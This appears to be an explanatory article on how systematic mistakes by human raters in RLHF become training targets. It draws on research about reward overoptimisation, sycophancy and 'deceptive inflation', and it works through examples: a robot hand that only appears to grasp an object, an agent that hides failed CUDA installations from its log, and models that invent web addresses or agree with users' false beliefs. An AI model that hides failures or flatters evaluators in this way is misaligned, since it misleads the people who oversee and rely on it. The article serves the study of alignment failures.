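# Rater exploitation in online human feedback: when evaluators' mistakes become the training target

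## How human labels steer training, and why they are collected afresh

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, to give answers that people approve of. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this as the standard framework for fitting language models to human preferences.

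When raters compare answers, their random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but their systematic mistakes do not. If raters tend to trust an answer because it sounds confident, training will push the model to sound confident whether or not it is right. Rater exploitation is a model's learned tendency to gain approval through such systematic mistakes, and the model need not intend it.

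During training, developers often collect new ratings of the model's current answers. These ratings correct the reward model's wrong guesses about unfamiliar answers, but they don't by themselves correct the raters' mistakes.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it as π, because training changes a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The policy usually starts as a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

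In the first step, labelling, the policy produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for marks out of ten, which sounds more informative, but found that the marks drifted during training as raters adjusted to what the policy was now producing.

Next, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number, r(x, y). The fit uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

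$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. The formula doesn't account for whether the raters are right, so if they pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher.

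The last step is policy optimisation. An algorithm (for years usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO, which changes the policy in small steps) samples answers, scores them and makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximises is not quite the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Without the factor β, its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In their style-writing tasks, it also kept the text coherent. Without it, their policy degenerated into strings of repeated words.

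The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by e^(1/β). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores so that one point was one standard deviation across the reference policy's answers, and they set β to 0.1 for news summaries. With these settings, an undeserved point multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum (they measured a considerable gap on a test task), but the calculation gives a sense of how strongly the procedure responds to small differences in score. The penalty limits the total drift, but it does not distinguish points an answer gained by being better from points it gained by fooling a rater.

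### What raters approve and what developers want

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are easily confused in discussions of RLHF. True quality, R*, is what the developer wants from an answer, such as a correct program. Measuring it typically requires experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Rater reward, R_human, is the approval that human raters give with the time, knowledge and attention they have. Training reward, R_train, is the signal the algorithm maximises, which in most systems is the reward model's score.

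Reward-model error is the difference between R_train and R_human, and rater error is the difference between R_human and R* (the theory decomposes their sum more formally). If a hallucinated citation scores well because the reward model was never trained on one like it, that is reward-model error. If it scores well because raters don't look citations up, that is rater error, since the reward model has correctly predicted the raters' judgment.

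R_human depends on who the raters are. Paid annotators follow written guidelines, and their employer can check their work and stop using them. They usually judge answers to questions they have no stake in. Users judge answers to their own questions and know best what they wanted, but they have no instructions and aren't paid to check anything. Most of them don't rate at all. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained on the heart emoji that users of the company's assistant can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly, so they carry some information but are a poor measure of whether the answer was correct.

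### Why one round of labels goes stale

Developers could collect all their comparisons at the start, on answers from π_ref, and fit the reward model once. But optimisation is meant to move the policy away from π_ref. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the reward model must then score answers unlike any in its training data. Some scores will be too low and some too high. The algorithm moves the policy towards answers whose scores are too high, because it treats higher scores as improvements.

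In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their comparison data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They optimised policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policies higher than the second did, a sign that the policies were exploiting quirks of the first model. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share failures, which this test would miss. These would include any mistakes common to the raters, since the same pool of people labelled both halves.

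*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a cleaner design, replacing the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model so that the experimenters could measure the true score directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines as optimisation continues. Because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true score, error in the learned reward model explains the whole decline.

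Collecting fresh labels is the usual remedy for reward model errors. In round k of iterated RLHF, developers sample pairs of answers from the previous round's policy and have raters compare them. They add these comparisons to the earlier ones, or replace the earlier ones, then fit a new reward model and optimise again. The training data now includes answers that were unfamiliar in the last round, and the new labels correct the score where the old reward model overrated something that raters dislike. Experiments with simulated raters can measure how much this helps. However, the new labels still reflect R_human, which includes the raters' mistakes. If the policy has drifted towards answers that raters overrate, raters will approve those answers when they see them, and the new reward model will have stronger evidence than the old one for scoring them highly.

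### What "online" can mean

Researchers use the word "online" for several arrangements, and they differ in how closely the raters' verdicts govern training.

The most common method is the one just described, in which developers retrain a reward model in each round. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) formalizes this method. Each batch contains a large number of prompts, the current policies generate two answers to each, and the policies are updated only after all the preferences have been collected. Developers work in batches because updating a large language model after every comparison would be far too expensive.

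Direct preference methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, do without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula above for the optimal policy. Solving that formula for the reward shows that r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. They can use old comparisons or comparisons of the policy's current outputs, but only the second approach is online. The policy in effect contains the reward model and has the same problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, found that the over-optimisation curve earlier work had fitted to ordinary RLHF also describes these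 methods well.

A third arrangement takes its signal from users' reactions, which in recommender systems can remove the need for a reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a video recommender with a reward model and training it directly on what users did. In live tests, the reward model raised watch time by 0.537% and the direct signals by 0.610%. The report argues that direct signals reduce reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. That is a fair point about reward-model error, but it leaves open whether people are glad afterwards about what they watched. Recommenders also get a watch time for every video they show, while chat assistants have no comparable signal for every message. Han and colleagues had hearts on only one message in a thousand, so they had to train a reward model, P[Love], to predict the reaction a message would get.

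Most systems called "online" therefore still contain a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human labels to train a summariser over two million episodes, or about 33 episodes per label, where an episode is one sampled answer that the reward model scores. Labels replace the reward model as the target only in the limit, when they are so frequent and plentiful that a flexible reward model's scores match the raters' judgements on everything the policy produces. Reward-model error then goes to zero, but rater error does not change.

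### The first experiments with people in the loop

The standard citation for labelling during training is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project that involved no language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and chose the clip that showed better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices while the agent trained against it. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. Results on the Atari games were more uneven, with 5,500 comparisons. People labelled less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues call using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive".

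Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the beginning, and training went badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys of the same repeated sequence. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

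This result has been influential, but no human took part in it. In the comparison between early and continuing labels, a program supplied the preferences and always chose the clip with the higher true score (700 labels per robotics task, averaged over five runs, and 5,500 per Atari game, averaged over three). The experiment shows that fresh labels repair reward-model error, but it could not have shown anything about rater error, because rater reward and true quality were identical. The method did allow for human fallibility by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which covers inattention but not being fooled.

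Related work does include a case of raters being fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the method, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it. The announcement gives no label counts or success rates, so the example doesn't show how common the problem was. To fix it, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. Without the lines, collecting more comparisons from the same raters and camera would presumably have kept rewarding the trick.

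Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to language. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles (the CNN/Daily Mail dataset) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). Raters working through the company Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers fitted the reward model once before training began, then collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times as they came in.

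Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Collecting labels during training also appeared to help. Against a model trained on the same number of labels, all from the original policy, the online model won 64% of Reddit comparisons and 65% of news comparisons (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, without explaining the difference). But the trained model lost to a baseline that only copied the first three sentences of the text, with 45% of the votes on Reddit and 40% on news.

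The trained model also copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, though it selected which ones to copy and skipped irrelevant openings. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the copying model's accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on reference summaries. But the instructions don't explain why raters preferred copied sentences so strongly to summaries that people had written. The researchers suspected that raters mainly checked for copying because it is quick to see whether a sentence appears in the source.

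That remains a suspicion, since nobody recorded how the raters worked, but it fits the agreement figures. On Reddit posts, two of the researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, where chance would give 25%. A researcher and a hired rater agreed only 38% of the time (the main text gives 46%). The case is also mixed, because copying made the summaries more accurate but no longer condensed the posts, and both are part of a summary's true quality.

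Continuous collection had also made the problem harder to catch. Scale AI checked its raters with hidden test questions built from the original model's summaries. As training changed the policy's style, these questions stopped resembling the rest of the work. By the time the system identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels could already be in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect labels in batches in future. They would train the policy against a frozen reward model, then take their time collecting and checking new labels before repeating the cycle. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, because a high score shows only that the model has fitted those raters.

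### Retraining on a schedule

Bai and colleagues routinely collected comparisons in batches. They first gathered 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from a 52-billion-parameter model before any RLHF, then 52,000 of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16). For about five weeks after that, they had crowdworkers compare answers from RLHF-trained policies, which they updated roughly weekly, and gathered another 22,000 comparisons. In each round they trained new reward models on the old and new data together, then trained new policies against those reward models. Because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's answers, they deployed several versions at once.

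To check that the gain did not come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Only a third of its data came from the weekly rounds, so the test does not separate the value of fresh labels from the value of comparing better answers. The reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell with each stage, from 74% to 70% to 67%, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart.

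Crowdworkers again judged success. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these workers for the quality of their writing, not of their labels, and that the workers agreed with the company's researchers on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers told workers in the instructions that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, though a dead link takes seconds to discover. It is impossible to tell from preference scores whether the weekly rounds taught the policies to invent more of these addresses. The paper does report gains on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods that does not depend on the crowdworkers, but those gains were for models trained without the weekly data.

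Laboratories' current practices are only partly public. OpenAI has said that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. The fullest recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025. In each cycle, the team deploys a model, gathers conversations from live traffic and internal testers, has trained annotators compare answers, fits new Bradley-Terry reward models and trains the next version. The declared goal is engagement, which live tests can measure directly, so a user who keeps chatting counts as a success by definition.

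To guard against known weaknesses in the labels, Nie and colleagues filter out comparisons in which the two answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, and ask annotators in every round whether an answer is a stock phrase. They also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and whether the conversation continued within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two, continuation and thumbs-up, to select examples for fine-tuning, and call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Han and colleagues, at the same company, had already included P[Love] in the training reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on annotators' labels.

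## What theory says a model learns when raters make mistakes

The gap between the score that training maximises and the quality that developers want is the sum of two errors:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R^* = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{human}}) + (R_{\text{human}} - R^*)$$

The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is rater error. The identity is trivial, since R_human cancels, but it makes clear why fresh labels shrink only the first bracket. Refitting the reward model moves R_train towards R_human, and R_train does not appear in the second bracket. (Strictly speaking, all of this concerns differences in score between answers to the same prompt.)

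Raters' errors in judging quality and the reward model's errors in predicting raters can have opposite signs. Suppose raters like invented citations, but the reward model is too crude to have learned this preference. It then scores answers with invented citations lower than raters would, which is closer to the answers' true quality. New labels on such answers would teach the reward model the raters' mistake and increase the total error.

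The error raters make on a given answer is fixed, but their average error depends on which answers the policy gives, and training changes that. If the policy moves towards answers that raters overrate, the average error grows even though no rater has become worse at judging.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose one answer is better than another by one point, so that unbiased raters pick it 73% of the time. The observed share will typically be within about four percentage points of 73% after 100 comparisons, and within about half a percentage point after 10,000.

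Carelessness does slightly more damage. If raters choose at random one time in ten, regardless of the pair, they pick the better answer only about 71% of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for this will estimate the gap between the two answers at 0.89 points instead of 1, though it will still rank them correctly.

If rater bias adds two points to the worse answer's score, and the better answer's true lead is smaller than that, the ranking reverses. Collecting 10,000 comparisons would then measure the biased gap as precisely as it would have measured the true gap without the bias.

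Random guessing can also produce a systematic error if raters guess more often on some kinds of answers than on others. For example, a rater who checks short proofs carefully but flips a coin on long ones will approve half of the long wrong proofs and almost none of the short wrong ones. A policy that can't find correct proofs then gets more approvals by making its wrong proofs longer.

### An invented example with a perfect reward model

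The following example uses made-up numbers. A policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt: correct, visibly wrong and convincingly wrong. Raters approve or reject each answer, and the reward model has no error, so its score is exactly the raters' approval rate. Training reaches the optimum given earlier, where each answer's share is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), with β = 0.1.

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Convincingly wrong |
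|---|---|---|---|
| Share before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Multiplier exp(r/β) | 2,981 | 2.7 | 8,103 |
| Share after training | 78.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |

This training run went well by most measures. Correctness rose from 50% to about 79%, and approval rose from 49% to 82%. Visibly wrong answers fell from nearly half of the output to almost none.

But the false positive rate rose from 18% to about 90%. Before training, nine in ten wrong answers were visibly wrong, and raters caught most of them. After training, almost all wrong answers were convincing. Approval also became a slightly worse guide to correctness. Before training, 82% of approved answers were correct, compared with 77% afterwards, even though the policy became much more accurate overall.

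If raters had approved the convincingly wrong answers only 10% of the time, the same training would have made the policy 99.9% correct. So rater error accounts for essentially all of the remaining wrong answers. This error would have been hard to spot before training, because raters underrated correct answers and overrated wrong ones by almost the same amount. They approved 49% of answers and 50% were correct, so a manager comparing the two totals would have concluded that the raters were about right. Training then changed the mix of answers, and the errors no longer cancelled out.

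The outcome depends on how strongly the penalty β limits optimisation. At β = 0.2, the policy would end up 84% correct, so lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises approval but reduces correctness by five percentage points. Below about β = 0.043, the policy would be wrong more often than before training, and as β approaches zero, the share of convincingly wrong answers approaches 100%. Another round of training from the new policy would shift the odds further toward these answers.

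The example was chosen to show the effect. It assumes that the policy already produces convincing errors 5% of the time and that raters prefer them to correct answers. If raters approved of these errors 70% of the time instead of 90%, which would still be a serious failure of rating, the errors' share of answers would fall from 5% to about 3.5%.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Theorists usually judge online learning by its regret, the total amount by which the policies used in each round fall short of the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Recent regret bounds for online RLHF are very good, but they don't necessarily mean that fresh labels solve the problem of rater mistakes.

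Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a procedure in which the learner draws a prompt each round and takes one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. A rater compares the two. The learner then refits its preference model to all the labels so far and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new fit under the KL penalty. It does not deliberately explore, whereas earlier methods with such guarantees favoured answers whose quality was uncertain. Wu and colleagues prove that regret after T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. The classical lower bound for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grows as √T. Ignoring constants, these rates give about 14 and 1,000 after a million rounds.

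The proof works because the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so the learner always has some chance of sampling any answer that the reference policy can give. The same factor multiplies the regret bound for general preferences, so its size matters. At β = 0.1, it is the 22,000 calculated earlier.

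*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gets an even stronger result by considering only the answer that the learned reward ranks highest, rather than the policy's exact probabilities. If the best answer always beats its rivals by some minimum margin, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, because mistakes about the top answer eventually become rare enough that their sum is finite.

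In both papers, though, R* is the function that generates the labels, which this discussion has been calling R_human. The rater prefers one answer to another with a probability that depends on the difference in R* between them. Neither paper has a separate symbol for what the developer wants. Both also assume that the learner's set of candidate functions contains R*. Their regret therefore measures how far the policy falls short under R_human. In the invented example, raters approve of convincingly wrong answers more than correct ones, so a learner that meets Kang's conditions will come to rank a convincingly wrong answer first, with little total regret.

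The proofs address how fast a learner can find out what its labels reward, so none of this is a defect in them. But when raters make mistakes, a faster rate means the model learns those mistakes sooner, along with the raters' correct judgments.

Kang's other main result is that expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, even when they are collected only once and only from the reference policy's answers. Under his assumptions, fresh labels are hardly needed. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which reward models trained only once became outdated, probably because the assumptions don't hold in practice. The candidate reward functions for a real reward model don't include the exact true one, and real reference policies almost never produce some of the answers that optimisation later finds.

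### An error budget for imperfect raters

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the labels from the truth. It models M imperfect sources, which could be annotators, experts or other models, and an ideal oracle that compares outputs according to the true reward. In each of K rounds, every source compares an output of the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's error in that round is the absolute difference between its probability of preferring the current policy's output and the oracle's probability. The error budget ω is an upper limit on each source's total error over the K rounds.

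Their algorithm weights the comparisons to limit the damage from bad ones. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of the two terms. The square root comes from random noise, and adding sources shrinks it. Over 10,000 rounds it is 100 with one source and 10 with a hundred. The ω does not shrink. When labels can be off by this much, more than one true reward is consistent with them, and the learner cannot tell which one it is facing. Raters whose biases point in different directions may well cancel each other out in practice, but the bound has to cover the case where they all share the same one.

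Treating biased labels as unbiased also increases regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all the labels has regret of about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With 10,000 rounds, one source and a budget of 10, that would be about 1,000, compared with 110 for the weighted method (again without constants).

A fixed error budget suits raters who are wrong occasionally. If raters are off by five percentage points in every round, the total error ω after K rounds is 0.05K, or 500 after 10,000 rounds. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round does not shrink to zero.

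The budget must also hold for any sequence of policies, including one that moves directly toward the answers raters misjudge most. Estimating ω for a real system would therefore require measuring raters' error rate on the answers that training will favour, which nobody has seen yet. Testing raters on a sample of ordinary answers would not be enough.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

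Shi and colleagues take the size of the raters' errors as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive the errors from the fact that raters do not see everything the model did. For example, someone using an assistant that searches the web can click thumbs up after reading the answer but not the pages the assistant opened.

In Lang and colleagues' model, the policy produces a sequence of states s, meaning everything that actually happens, with a true total reward G(s). The rater sees only an observation of this sequence, such as a log file. From the log, the rater forms a belief about what might have happened and values the log at the average of G over those possibilities, written G_obs(s). The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G.

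Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it takes G_obs for the true reward. Even with unlimited comparisons, it ends up maximising

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(s)] \quad \text{instead of} \quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}[G(s)]$$

J_obs is how good the policy's behaviour looks on average, and J is how good it is. For a single sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the reverse. Averaged over the policy's behaviour, they account for the whole discrepancy:

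$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fail relative to a truly optimal one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more and it looks better to them. "Deceptive" here means that training systematically produces false beliefs, and doesn't imply intent. A policy shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less but it is actually worse, because it has given up real value to make its good conduct visible. They compare this to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to document last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

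The paper's main theorem is that a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show at least one of deceptive inflation and overjustification, compared with any policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. The policy that RLHF selects has the higher J_obs, and the truly optimal policy has the higher J. So J_obs − J is larger for the selected policy, which means that E⁺ − E⁻ is larger too. Either E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

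The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited and that optimisation is perfect, with no KL penalty. It also assumes that the rater's belief after seeing a given log doesn't depend on the policy, whereas an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would make no error on average. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute expected values over everything that might have happened, but regard the assumption that they do as generous to the raters.

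### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add code to the installation command to suppress error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing. A rater who knew about the hidden failure would deduct a further r points.

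If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped after installing them, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Suppose the rater thinks these equally likely, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and r is 1. The total is 1 if the agent stopped and −5 if it hid a failure, so the rater values the log at −2. An honest log of a failed installation is worth −4, so hiding the failure raises the rater's estimate by two points even though it lowers the actual total by one.

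| What the agent does after the drivers | True value J | Value to the rater J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the policy in the last row, which the rater overestimates by 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues simulated this ten times and got the same policy each time. The simulation used seven states and a synthetic rater, so it checks the algebra but isn't evidence about people.

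The agent gains by hiding errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r measures how much the rater minds hidden errors. The threshold here is 83%, so the agent gains even though this rater suspects a hidden failure half the time. If the rater minded hidden errors much more, with r = 5, a suspicion above 50% would deter the agent from hiding them.

More suspicion isn't always better. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Stopping earns 1 point, but a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater can see exactly what happened, so RLHF selects this option. The result is overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a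 failure.

In a second example, the agent should install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation logs nothing. If the installation would succeed half the time, and the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent does best by not trying to install NumPy.

The formal results cover raters who cannot see some of what they are judging. Many other raters have access to the information but don't look at it, such as those who never open the citations in an answer. It seems reasonable to treat what such a rater took in as the observation, and then the same reasoning applies, but Lang and colleagues prove nothing about limited time or expertise.

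### What remains unknown even if the raters' beliefs are known

One remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and what they would have believed, so that it can infer the true reward from the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases, but that in others the true reward can't be recovered even with unlimited comparisons.

They write the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B**, which turns the value of every possible sequence of events into the value of every possible log. The choices reveal **B**·G, up to a constant. If some change to G leaves **B**·G the same, the choices can't detect it. Not every change to G is possible, because G has to come from adding up rewards for individual states; the matrix Γ does this adding. What remains undetermined is the set

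$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

which they call the ambiguity. It contains the changes that come from some assignment of rewards to states and that average out to zero under the rater's beliefs for every log.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, the learner can infer only their average value from the rater's choices. Raising the value of success with errors suppressed by 4 points and lowering the value of success with errors logged by 4 would leave all of those choices unchanged, but the best policy would then be to suppress errors. The learner cannot rule out this altered reward. In the simulation of the first CUDA case, the version that correctly modelled the rater's beliefs still learned to hide errors.

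The corrected method found the best policy in the other three cases that Lang and colleagues tried. In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, so the rater's choices determine the reward. In the second CUDA case the ambiguity is not zero, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in modeling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

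That is some reassurance, but nobody has a matrix of a real rater's beliefs, and it would vary between raters. The CUDA ambiguity would disappear if the rater could see the command that the agent ran, but not if the rater only made more comparisons of the same logs.

### When optimisation increases agreement with users

A language model is sycophantic if it endorses what the user seems to believe even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask exactly when training will make this more common. They begin with a fixed reward r and the same optimum that the invented example used. Let g(x, y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then the change in its average from the reference policy to the optimum π* is

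$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's strength, so their formulas have βr where this one has r/β.) The covariance is positive if, among the answers the reference policy already gives, the sycophantic ones have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than the rest. Training makes sycophancy more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

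The formula applies to any trait, so we can check it on the three invented answers. If g marks the convincingly wrong ones, their multiplier is 8,103 and the average multiplier of the others is 1,570. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × (8,103 − 1,570), or about 310, and the average multiplier over all answers is 1,897. Dividing the covariance by this average gives an increase of 16.4 percentage points, which raises the share of convincingly wrong answers from 5% to 21.4%, as before.

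Because the covariance involves an exponential, the effect depends on how strongly the policy is optimised. When the KL penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers have a higher mean reward. As the penalty weakens, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and a few sycophantic answers with exceptional scores can make sycophancy rise even if their mean reward is lower. The invented example shows this if g marks all wrong answers. Raters approve of only 18% of them on average, against 80% of correct ones, so light optimisation makes errors rarer. Below about β = 0.043, optimisation makes errors more common, entirely because of the 5% of answers that were convincingly wrong.

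Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. For each prompt, they take all pairs of one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward has a higher mean for agreeing answers than for correcting ones precisely when this average is positive. If the formula describes them only approximately, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on how bad the fit is.

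Because the average is over log-odds, it can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

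These results assume unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any score, and a training algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. They also apply only to traits the reference policy already shows. If that policy never agrees with a false belief, for example, the covariance is zero.

To test whether the condition holds in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers had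 the higher mean score and reduced it on the rest.

The second test supports the covariance argument quite directly. It is weaker evidence about raters, because no one in the experiment rated anything. The scores are R_train, so the preference for agreement on those prompts could come from the raters who labelled the reward models' training data or from the reward models' own errors. On most prompts, the correction scored higher than agreement.

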